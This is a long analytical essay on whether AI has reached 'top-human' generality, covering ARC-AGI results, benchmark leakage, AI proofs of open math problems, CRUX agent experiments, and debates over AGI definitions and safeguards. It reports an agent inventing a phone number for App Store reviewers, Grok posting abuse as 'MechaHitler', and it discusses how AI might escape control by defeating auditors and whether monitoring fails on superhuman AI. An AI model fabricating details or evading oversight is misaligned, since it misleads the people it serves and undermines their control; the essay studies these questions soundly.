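Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of colored grids, each pair with a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow, or to let each shape fall until it hits something. Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that there are only about a thousand puzzles, each with its own rule. Solving them requires only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so having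 memorized a lot shouldn't help much.

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format, but its puzzles often combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with simple turn-based games that have no instructions. The player must try actions to see what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

| Version | What the solver has to do | Human results | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
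|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from a few examples | 64% on average | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer several interacting rules | At least two people solved every puzzle | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Discover a game's rules and goal by playing | People could solve every game | 100% |

The AI scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. H-ARC, a 2024 study at New York University, measured the 64% on the public evaluation set. The human results for the other two versions show that the tasks are possible for people, not that a typical person solves them all.

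Scores on the games rose suddenly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September.

GPT-6 Astra also needed little experience with each game. ARC Prize set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Astra used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games. Astra kept notes in a shorthand it had made up, recording where things were and what order moves had to come in. These notes suggest that it had built a working model of each game.

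This is impressive by Chollet's standard, but it doesn't show that Astra meets the joint essay's threshold. A median player would beat the baseline on about half of the levels, so Astra is much better than a typical player who finishes. This comparison doesn't measure Astra against the best players.

### The software around the model

ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second setup uses features from the model's developer that preserve its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports similar gaps for later models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with OpenAI's features. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on the standard setup, 81.2%.

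The second setup seems the fairer comparison with people, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago as they play, and it gives the model no information about the game. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it treats all companies alike and because ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to manage with it. The size of the gap suggests that models often worked out a game's rules and then lost track of them, which is a weakness of memory more than of generalization.

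Astra's 99.9% score cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed, so $19,000 would have paid for more than 1,000 human attempts. AI now needs fewer actions than ordinary players, but people were still much cheaper.

Results on the puzzles suggest that prices may not stay high for long. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the 2025 contest, gives the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 as 24%, at 20 cents a task. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard using a freely available model and four graphics processors for twelve hours. The same team's system for the games scored 75.6% without training on any of the test games. It kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the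 ideas it had ruled out.

### How a high score can mislead

A benchmark needs precise tasks that can be scored automatically, and developers can train AI on the same kind of task. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that some platforms are used both to test AI agents and to train them. Keeping the test questions secret helps less than one might expect if the AI was trained on thousands of very similar questions.

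ARC Prize noticed a sign of this in 2025. The models received its puzzles as grids of digits, and some referred to the correct color for each digit although nobody had given them the colors. Their training data presumably included ARC puzzles, so the format was no longer new to them. This isn't necessarily cheating, since the public puzzles are all over the internet.

Vakde therefore considers ARC-AGI-1 unsolved as a test of how little data a system needs. He trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles alone, for 67 cents, and it solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. By December 2026, another small network trained from scratch had reached 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal. These scores are low next to GPT-6.2's, but researchers can say exactly what the small networks were trained on, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for GPT-6.2.

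Answers to test questions can also leak, as they did from GAIA in the Princeton reliability tests. Leaks probably don't explain the results on ARC-AGI-2. Four teams passed 85% in the contest, where systems run without internet access on puzzles that ARC Prize has kept hidden. But when ARC Prize tests a commercial model, it has to send the questions to the developer's computers and trust the developer not to use them.

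Scores can also be too low. An agent that could book a flight may fail a web benchmark because it hits a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model got past the first level in the official setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol completing all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

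Even a score free of all these problems may measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. SWE-bench, for example, gives agents real bugs from software projects and runs tests on their repairs. The people who maintain the projects would reject many of the repairs that pass, because good code also has to be readable and fit the rest of the program. Similarly, ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI, because the ARC Prize games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. By contrast, the satellite company's market has no fixed rules, and the client may not be sure what she wants to know.

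### The prediction about benchmarks

In November 2025, Kapoor and colleagues thought AI might "saturate" most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, meaning that it would match or beat human experts on them. They were referring to every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5, and to a single system that developers hadn't tuned for each test. They thought AI might even saturate all three versions of ARC-AGI.

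The part about ARC-AGI nearly came true within a year, when GPT-6.2 scored above 95% on all three versions. When Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that the joint essay names, came out in January 2025, the leading models scored below 10%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The essay's test is whether AI would outscore a specialist on questions from her own field, which an overall score can't show. The writer Benjamin Todd had predicted that by the end of 2026 models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems that the essay doesn't mention. In an October review of AI forecasts, he reported that they had reached 94% by September.

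So the prediction both camps made is well on its way to coming true, possibly ahead of schedule, which doesn't favor either camp. Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks have poor construct validity, so AI could master SWE-bench and still be unable to replace software engineers. AI 2027 agrees that scores exaggerate usefulness, but sees a smaller gap between the two. It gives more weight to a few benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning.

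A test also can't show which of two models is better once both score nearly 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, found that most benchmarks saturate in this way too quickly to show long-term trends. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version of its benchmark in early 2027 to test the ability to create new ideas.

### Open problems in mathematics

AI's mathematical results in 2026 are the strongest evidence that it can generalize, because it solved problems that nobody had solved before, so the answers could not have leaked into its training data.

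In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which did badly on ARC Prize's games in July, had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks.

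AI's successes go beyond a few lucky cases. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching through enough candidates, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

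The problems were new, but models train on an enormous amount of mathematics, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Developers can therefore let a model attempt many problems and reward it for correct proofs. They can also run thousands of agents and keep the one proof that works. If all of OpenAI's agents ran for the full 88 hours, together they did about a century of continuous work. That sounds inefficient by Chollet's standard, though mathematicians had also worked on the problem for many years without solving it.

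The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI started using the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the central idea came from people, the proof is weaker evidence that AI can find an approach to an unfamiliar problem.

Toby Ord, who proposed the constant failure rate, has pointed out that proving things is different from asking good questions. People had stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely, and agreed that it mattered, long before any AI worked on it. According to Faisal, ARC Prize makes a similar distinction, concluding from the year's results that AI can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has formalized them.

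The results still fit poorly with the shared prediction in the joint essay that AI would be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. One could reply that mathematics isn't science in the sense intended, or that agents working on a problem chosen by people aren't independent. But few people in 2025 would have expected a system that couldn't generalize to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It seems fairer to conclude that AI can generalize extremely well in a field where it has trained heavily and can check its own results. That leaves open whether it can do so where answers can't be checked automatically, as in most jobs.

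### Publishing an app

A Princeton-led team set up CRUX, a project to run regular open-world evaluations, which follow an agent through one long real task. The team includes Kapoor and Narayanan as well as researchers from government, industry and nonprofit groups.

In the first CRUX experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, which was the easy part, the agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill out Apple's forms and respond to the review process. It succeeded, but it forgot where it had stored the right login details and invented a phone number for the reviewers. One of these errors required a person to step in.

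The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had approved the app. The team warned Apple a month before publishing the result, since a process this cheap could flood the store with spam.

This shows an agent can handle real websites and a process its developers don't control. It's weaker evidence of generalization, because people publish apps every day and there are plenty of instructions to learn from. A harder test would require doing something nobody has done yet.

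### A shadow evaluation of research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found such tasks in two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent each paper's main research question, but not its methods or findings, and had it write its own paper. The original authors then graded the agent's paper. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

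One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the tables of data given to a model differ in character from the data it learned from. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use for each paper, extra computing power for experiments, and access to the open web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas also resembled those the human authors had started with.

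Their papers were still bad. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the paper on personas a 2 out of 6, a rejection. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the other paper a 1, a strong rejection. The agent behind that second paper had tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues traced the failures to five causes.

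| Weakness | What happened |
|---|---|
| Judging what good research requires | The agents rejected ideas after small tests on handpicked or artificial data |
| Solving problems creatively | When AI reviewers criticized the design, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats |
| Backtracking | One agent gave up six approaches within fourteen hours and never found another, with more than 100 hours left |
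| Managing resources | Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000, although its own reviewer still rejected the paper |
| Following instructions | Both papers broke the nine-page limit |

The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The AI reviewer it consulted found many of the faults that Africa later found, but listed the serious ones among so many minor ones that the agent treated them all as about equally important. Better AI reviewers might therefore help a lot. However, both papers deserved rejection, so this experiment can't show whether the reviewer could recognize a good paper.

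The agents failed when their first plan stopped working. Until then, they could rely on what researchers usually do, such as reading the literature and testing the obvious ideas. After that, they had to decide which results to believe and what else was worth trying. No program could score those decisions, which may be why training had prepared the agents less well for them. This goes further than Ord's point, because the agents already had a good question and still couldn't tell what would count as a good answer.

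Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and because they had answered the same questions themselves, they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge could have influenced the design. A software fault interrupted one run 14 times and the other 5 times. To check whether the software had caused the mistakes, the team repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program. The model made most of the same mistakes, though it used up its budget in just over two days.

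The experiment also had no human control. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months, and a top researcher from another field might not have produced a publishable paper in six days either. The broken page limit and the unspent money would still be failures, but without a human control, the grades are hard to compare with the joint essay's threshold.

The models tested are no longer current, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, on more papers. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly met an acceptable standard when designing AI evaluations for METR, so Opus 4.8's weaknesses may already be less severe in newer models.

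### What a convincing test would need

A test of top-human generalization could combine the strengths of these studies. The organizers might collect 100 unpublished assignments from a dozen fields, including some, like the satellite report, that no program can grade. The AI company would have to hand over one fixed system before anyone wrote the assignments, so that the company couldn't train it for them. The company would also have to disclose what related material the system had been trained on, so that others could judge how new the work was.

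The human competitors should also be new to the work, because generalizing means coping outside one's own field. The AI should compete against a first-rate analyst who has never studied satellites, rather than a satellite specialist. Both would get the same time and the same access to tools and information, and the organizers would record what each attempt cost.

Experts would then choose the better of the two reports without knowing which one the AI wrote. An editor might have to rewrite both in the same style, because experts can sometimes recognize AI prose. If the AI generalized as well as the top humans, the experts should prefer its work about half the time. With 20 assignments, chance alone could shift the result by about 22 percentage points in either direction, and with 100 assignments by about 10. The organizers would also have to check each field separately, because strong work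 in mathematics could offset poor work in other fields in the overall result.

This would be expensive but feasible. At the $3,000 CRUX allowed for each paper, model use for 100 assignments would cost $300,000, which is little for a large AI company. Hiring the human competitors and expert graders would probably cost more. The organizers could use each assignment only once, because it would become training material after publication. Testing the next model would require 100 new assignments.

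## Is matching top humans the right place to draw the line?

Under the joint essay's definition, an AI system would be strong AGI if it performed about as well as first-rate people in every field of such a test and matched the best of them at reliability, learning and adapting. Other researchers draw the line lower, or base it on AI's effects instead of its abilities. Six months before signing the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no such line would matter much.

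### Rival definitions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cared mainly about how much AI would change society. *agi (disambiguation)* (Sun, 2025) quotes his definition of transformative AI as a future AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately allowed for AI that lacks many human abilities. An AI that could only design drugs and materials might be transformative, but it would not be strong AGI.

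Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade AI by the share of skilled adults it outperforms. "Competent" AI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults at most tasks, "expert" AI the 90th and "virtuoso" AI the 99th, while "superhuman" AI beats everyone (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*). In 2024, the leading systems had not reached even the competent level. Morris and colleagues thought that most people who talk about AGI mean roughly that level, which would put the joint essay's standard two or three levels higher. A system could also meet the standard at "most tasks" and still fall short at many others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats every system as either narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they prefer five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how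 varied those tasks are.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. It adapts psychologists' tests of ten mental abilities, such as working memory, reasoning and visual processing, and awards up to ten points for each. The paper is about "human-level AI" rather than "economy-level AI", and it doesn't present the score as a prediction of how much work AI will automate.

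OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, agree that such AI would have large effects, but they consider it a category error to look for this property in a laboratory. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had an easier definition to check. According to a report in The Information cited by Sun, AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could earn $100 billion in profits.

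| Definition | Standard | Comparison group | Does it require deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's transformative AI | A change as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution | None | In practice, yes |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | A set percentile at most tasks | Skilled adults | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | Equal versatility and proficiency across ten mental abilities | A well-educated adult | No |
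| OpenAI's charter | Better at most economically valuable work | "Humans", not specified further | Not stated, but hard to judge without it |
| The joint essay's strong AGI | At least as good at every listed ability, and faster and cheaper | Top humans | Only for AI to stop being normal |

An AI could meet some of these standards long before others. The joint essay's full definition is the only one in the table that mentions cost.

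### Which humans are the top ones?

"Top humans" could mean the best person in the world at each task. To match them on the satellite report, an AI would have to interview customers as well as the best interviewer, forecast sales as well as the best forecaster, and write as well as the best business writer. Probably no one could do all three. If talents were unrelated, only one person in ten billion would be in the top tenth at ten different skills (0.1¹⁰), and there are about eight billion people. Real talents tend to go together, so such people may well exist, but nobody is the best at all ten. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by ruling out a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that educated people know and can do.

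The phrase could also mean one excellent generalist, like the analyst who had never studied satellites and still wrote a useful report. This reading fits "humans in the cloud". It also fits the argument about switching tasks, because displaced workers look for new work as individuals.

The right comparison might instead be an organization. The best analyst works with colleagues, a checker and a manager who knows the client, and the full definition of strong AGI includes coordination. It would be odd to compare the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem with a single mathematician. When Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, they specified "particularly teams of humans", especially teams with simple automated tools.

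In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his co-authors reply to this prediction by arguing that there is no fixed "human level" at forecasting or anything else. The best person in a city of a million will usually beat the best in a village of a hundred. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed to be the limit of human forecasting. Then Philip Tetlock identified a small group of amateurs who did better, and later methods of combining many people's forecasts beat those individuals. A line drawn at top humans therefore moves whenever people find better methods.

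The best tool an analyst can use in 2026 is AI itself, so a comparison with top humans has to specify whether they may use it. Allowing it would not always make them harder to beat. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that people working with AI have often done worse than the better of the two working alone, although most of the experiments used older and simpler systems.

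Matching top humans may be too high a bar for judging when AI will displace workers. AI only has to be better value than the people who would otherwise get the job, and they are rarely the best in the world. The bar may also be too low for judging when AI could escape human control. To do that, AI would have to defeat organizations that have auditors, locked accounts and courts behind them. Matching one top human would not be enough, though many copies working together might manage it.

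### Strong at nearly everything

AI's abilities are jagged, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that look easier. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories, and its total was 57 out of 100. An AI with the same zero and perfect scores in the other nine abilities would get 90, which makes it sound almost finished. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes adding up the scores because excellence in one ability can hide the complete absence of another.

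*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that parity with an educated adult has to hold across the whole profile, so the systems of 2025 failed, however high their total scores were. The joint essay has a similar rule.

This rule can make the threshold a poor guide to AI's effects. An AI might beat the best people at reliability, adapting and generalizing but forget everything overnight. It could still translate contracts, prepare tax returns and answer most customer complaints, because each of these jobs takes less than a day and the background can be kept in a file. Firms would also redesign work to suit it. A supermarket scanner can't recognize a tin of tomatoes, so manufacturers print a barcode on the label. If firms made similar changes for an AI with no memory, millions of people might lose their jobs to a system that never became strong AGI. Economic growth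 might still be ordinary, because the work that still needed humans would limit it.

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with their opponents that AI will probably have transformative effects long before it equals people in every respect, as they wrote in *AGI is not a milestone*. They see this as a reason to stop looking for a threshold, whereas *AI 2027* treats it as a reason to expect AI to stop being a normal technology before it reaches that level.

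Even a single ability can be hard to classify as above or below human level. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on RE-Bench, which tests research engineering. The best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when given two hours for each task, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when given 32 hours. Those agents are long out of date, but any claim that AI has matched top researchers still depends on how much time they both get.

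### What is true by definition

Kapoor and colleagues conclude from the definition of strong AGI that it would "necessarily" be better than people at moving to new tasks. But an AI that only matched people would not be better than them. The conclusion follows only with the part of the full definition that makes strong AGI faster and cheaper. It is then true by definition, just as a perfect lie detector would necessarily catch every liar, and doesn't show whether strong AGI is possible.

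Several parts of the argument are still open questions of fact, including whether the four abilities, as researchers can measure them, are enough for an AI to take up new work. A job may also require tact, a license or a body. An AI could do very well on tests of learning and generalization and still need months of preparation at every new firm.

Researchers could check this by comparing how long AI takes to take over new tasks with how long displaced workers need to retrain. They could start timing when firms begin hiring people for a task that didn't exist before, such as checking an AI's sources, and stop when AI does most of it. Displaced workers could still move into new tasks if AI took several years longer than retraining, but they would be losing that option if AI took over the tasks before they could finish retraining, whatever anyone called the AI. The researchers would probably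 need employers' records, because official statistics lag.

Whether employers would then choose the AI is also a factual question, since scarce computing power or legal requirements might keep people in work. The two camps disagree most about another factual question, whether anyone can build strong AGI within the decade. The definition clarifies their disagreement but is not evidence for either side.

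### The case that the threshold matters too little

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a definite goal, because an explosion is impossible to miss and the bomb immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI to be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. If informed people can disagree about whether a milestone has been reached, reaching it can't have changed the world much.

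They also imagine a much better version of o3 that always finds the right web page and can download and run any program it needs. It would play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine. By some definitions it would be AGI, although it would learn nothing from experience and would probably fail badly at many real tasks. This is a good objection to definitions based on a wide range of tasks, but not to the joint essay's threshold, because a system that can't learn fails one of its conditions.

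Another of their arguments applies to every definition of AGI, whether it is based on AI's effects, its inner workings or its behavior in tests. Nobody can apply a definition based on effects until the effects have happened. Definitions based on inner workings are hard to apply because researchers can't easily observe whether an AI understands or reasons as people do. And if the definition is a score on a test, developers will train AI to pass the test. The joint essay's threshold is mostly about behavior, so the best available evidence that AI had met it would be good performance in real jobs, and that evidence would also arrive late.

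They also expect the usual obstacles to adoption to remain after any company announces AGI. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was remarkable because it lasted for decades. They conclude that a declaration of AGI would not be "an actionable event" for businesses or governments.

They could still sign the joint essay, partly because its threshold requires deployment. They also hold that whether a system counts as AGI depends on its environment as well as its design. In their view, people will be able to say that the threshold has been crossed only after much of the economy has changed. Historians could use such a threshold to judge which camp was right, but it would be of little use as a warning.

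The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, could reply that many important changes have no visible starting point. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* agrees that progress will be continuous, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the point next to it but nobody would want to ski down. A gradual change can still be too fast for institutions. The lack of a sharp boundary makes it harder to say when to act, but that is as much a reason to act early as to wait.

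### Intelligence and power

In October 2026, The Ezra Klein Show interviewed Narayanan in the episode "Intelligence Isn't Power" and asked whether AI is an "alien mind" or something more familiar. The distinction in the title is central to his essays with Kapoor, which define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly and power as the ability to change one's environment. Capability is a property of the AI system, while its power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do.

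Kapoor and Narayanan's example is the description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei lists capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. He also lists ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people, which an AI can do only if somebody gives it an account, a budget or a laboratory. They argue that people can withhold such access at any level of capability, so there is no critical point after which human control becomes impossible. In AI as Normal Technology, they add that AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside the AI.

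If they are right, an AI could match top humans at all four abilities and still be a tool. The threshold would then matter for employment but not much for safety.

Alexander and his co-authors have two replies. One answers Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale with an old joke about size. A forty-foot snake that is six inches wide may be larger or smaller than a person, depending on how one measures, but a jumbo jet is larger on any sensible measure. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but he was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew. If AI became that much more capable than people, the exact way of measuring intelligence would no longer matter.

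This shows that a large difference in intelligence can be real, but not that the more intelligent party ends up in charge, so their other reply is more important. They say Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious organizations, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest ones will decide how much power AI gets. In July 2025, for example, the social network X updated its built-in chatbot, Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. The company took Grok down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it was back.

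Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to avoid poorly controlled AI because it hurts business, and they want regulation to strengthen that incentive. The Grok episode is in one way a weak counterexample, because they predict caution mainly where errors have serious consequences, and offensive posts do less damage than a failed medical device. But their original essay leaves out military AI, which they say needs separate analysis. Armed forces have dangerous equipment and a strong reason to act before their rivals. The AI Futures Project team objects that an argument against an AI arms race is incomplete if it leaves out the military.

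The distinction seems sound, because a brilliant person in prison has very little power. The two sides disagree about whether people will keep AI's power similarly limited as it becomes more useful. Many jobs are impossible without some power. The agent in the first CRUX experiment, for instance, couldn't have published its app without login details. Its access was narrow and people were watching it. An AI that took over a whole job from a top professional would need much broader access, and a company that insisted on approving every step would lose most of the benefit.

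### The case that the threshold comes too late

The AI 2027 team notes that AI may stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI. They say the users who matter most to their thesis are AI companies, governments and armed forces, which helps explain why. An AI that did AI research better than anyone but couldn't book a flight would not meet the threshold, but it would worry them far more than one that booked travel perfectly.

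*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further than the note and describes AI as already abnormal in 2025 because of how it was spreading. Its evidence includes surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62% of programmers used AI to write code, and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of these people had not waited for their employers. A hospital that buys a tool to predict sepsis has to hold meetings, sign contracts and train its staff, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what she has missed. Alexander, who is a doctor, does this regularly. He and his co-authors think AI spreads so easily because it is general and can fit into work much as a human assistant does.

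Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that many users spend very little time with AI. The AI Futures Project team reply that time is a bad measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. They also mention press reports from April 2025 that the American government might have used a chatbot to work out its new tariffs. The government denied this, but if the reports were true, a single chatbot session affected world trade.

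These examples show that AI can spread quickly and influence serious decisions, but not that people have lost control of it. The doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still decides on the treatment, so she is using AI as a tool in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. But the survey figure would be the same even if she stopped checking the chatbot's advice. To learn whether doctors are still in control, researchers would have to find out how often they override AI and whether they do so in the right cases.

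Other critics think AI differs from earlier technologies in kind, however fast it spreads. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) calls it "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. These critics have a point, since an engineer can explain why a motor turns, but AI developers have to test a trained model to find out what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with cars works for unpredictable social effects but is weaker for the machine itself, because AI models have to be tested for deceptive behavior and cars did not.

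Still, AI's technical progress has sometimes been easier to predict than its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "What 2026 looks like", as eerily accurate, but they say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Someone can therefore know roughly how capable AI will be, or that it has crossed a capability threshold, without knowing what people will do with it.

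Much of this dispute arises because "normal" has several meanings. AI could be abnormal in how fast it is adopted or how it works internally while people remain in control of it. The joint essay describes normal AI as a tool that is adopted gradually as people move to new tasks, which fits most of what Alexander and his co-authors describe.

### Watters's objection to the word

Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, rejects the term for a different reason in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk she gave in November to an audience interested in AI in education. She objects that "normal technology" belongs to a familiar story in which science and technology always move toward progress and everyone else has to adjust. She doesn't think AI is about to become superintelligent.

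Watters draws on the historian David Noble, whose *Forces of Production* describes how corporate and military interests shaped automation in American factories after the Second World War. In Noble's account, engineers presented themselves as independent servants of progress, which protected their work from political scrutiny. Watters wants people to give AI that scrutiny by asking who benefits from it. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book was called *AI Snake Oil*, and wonders whether AI has begun to work as its sellers promised or whether people have simply become used to the false claims.

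This is partly unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, as she admits it may be. They reject the idea that technology determines its own effects, and much of their essay is about the choices people can make. They also count growing inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power among the risks of a normal technology.

Her objection does show that the threshold overlooks which people are in charge. The joint essay compares AI with humans and discusses whether people would still be in charge, but "people" could mean workers, voters, or the owners of a few companies. A firm might use AI far below the level of top humans to watch its staff all day and set their pay. By the joint essay's standard that AI would be normal, yet the staff would have no more say over it than if it were superhuman. Teachers or nurses who want to refuse an AI system don't need to know whether it is close to strong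 AGI.

### What depends on the line

Governments need to consider the threshold only if it affects which safeguards work. The two camps agree on many safeguards for present-day AI but disagree about how well they will work as AI improves.

| Safeguard | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI 2027 authors |
|---|---|---|
| Audits, monitoring and limited access | Expect them to go on helping as AI becomes more capable | Expect them to work on weaker AI and fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman |
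| Alignment | Helpful, but other controls can manage AI's effects | Extremely important for strong AGI |
| Keeping AI out of critical systems | People can limit its power at any level of capability | Necessary now, though AI might take on important decisions after rigorous proof that it is safe |
| Restricting who can build advanced AI | Opposed, because it concentrates the market and makes society less resilient | Favor rules for companies and treaties between countries |

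Narayanan and Kapoor base these safeguards on ordinary computer security. Phishing emails, for example, trick people into giving away passwords. Companies defend against them by filtering messages, blocking dangerous websites and training staff, not by trying to stop criminals from writing emails. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build defenses around AI than rely on the model to behave well. They also warn that a model can infer its user's intentions only if it has a lot of personal information, and that giving it this information creates new risks.

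Alexander and his co-authors accept this for weak attackers. They borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and everyone else. A good password is enough protection against everyone but Mossad, which nothing can stop. An intelligence agency facing such an opponent has to worry about whether its own people are loyal, however good its locks are, and the equivalent worry for AI is whether it is aligned. Alexander and his co-authors still want controls in the early stages, and in one ending of AI 2027 a mediocre control system gains enough time for humanity to survive.

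Neither side has tested its view on AI beyond the threshold, since none exists. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework would have failed if strong AGI arrived within the decade, so they can't rely on it to show that their safeguards would work in that world. AI 2027 can't establish how far beyond top humans AI would have to be before the controls failed. A system that only just matched the best people might be no harder to contain than a talented and dishonest employee, except that it could work faster and run as thousands of copies.

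The camps also disagree about how much a short lead is worth. Kapoor and Narayanan think American limits on chip exports can widen the US lead over China by a few months at most, which would hardly matter if AI's effects take decades. They would rather help businesses and public services use AI well. If strong AGI brought the rapid changes described in AI 2027, a few months could matter a great deal.

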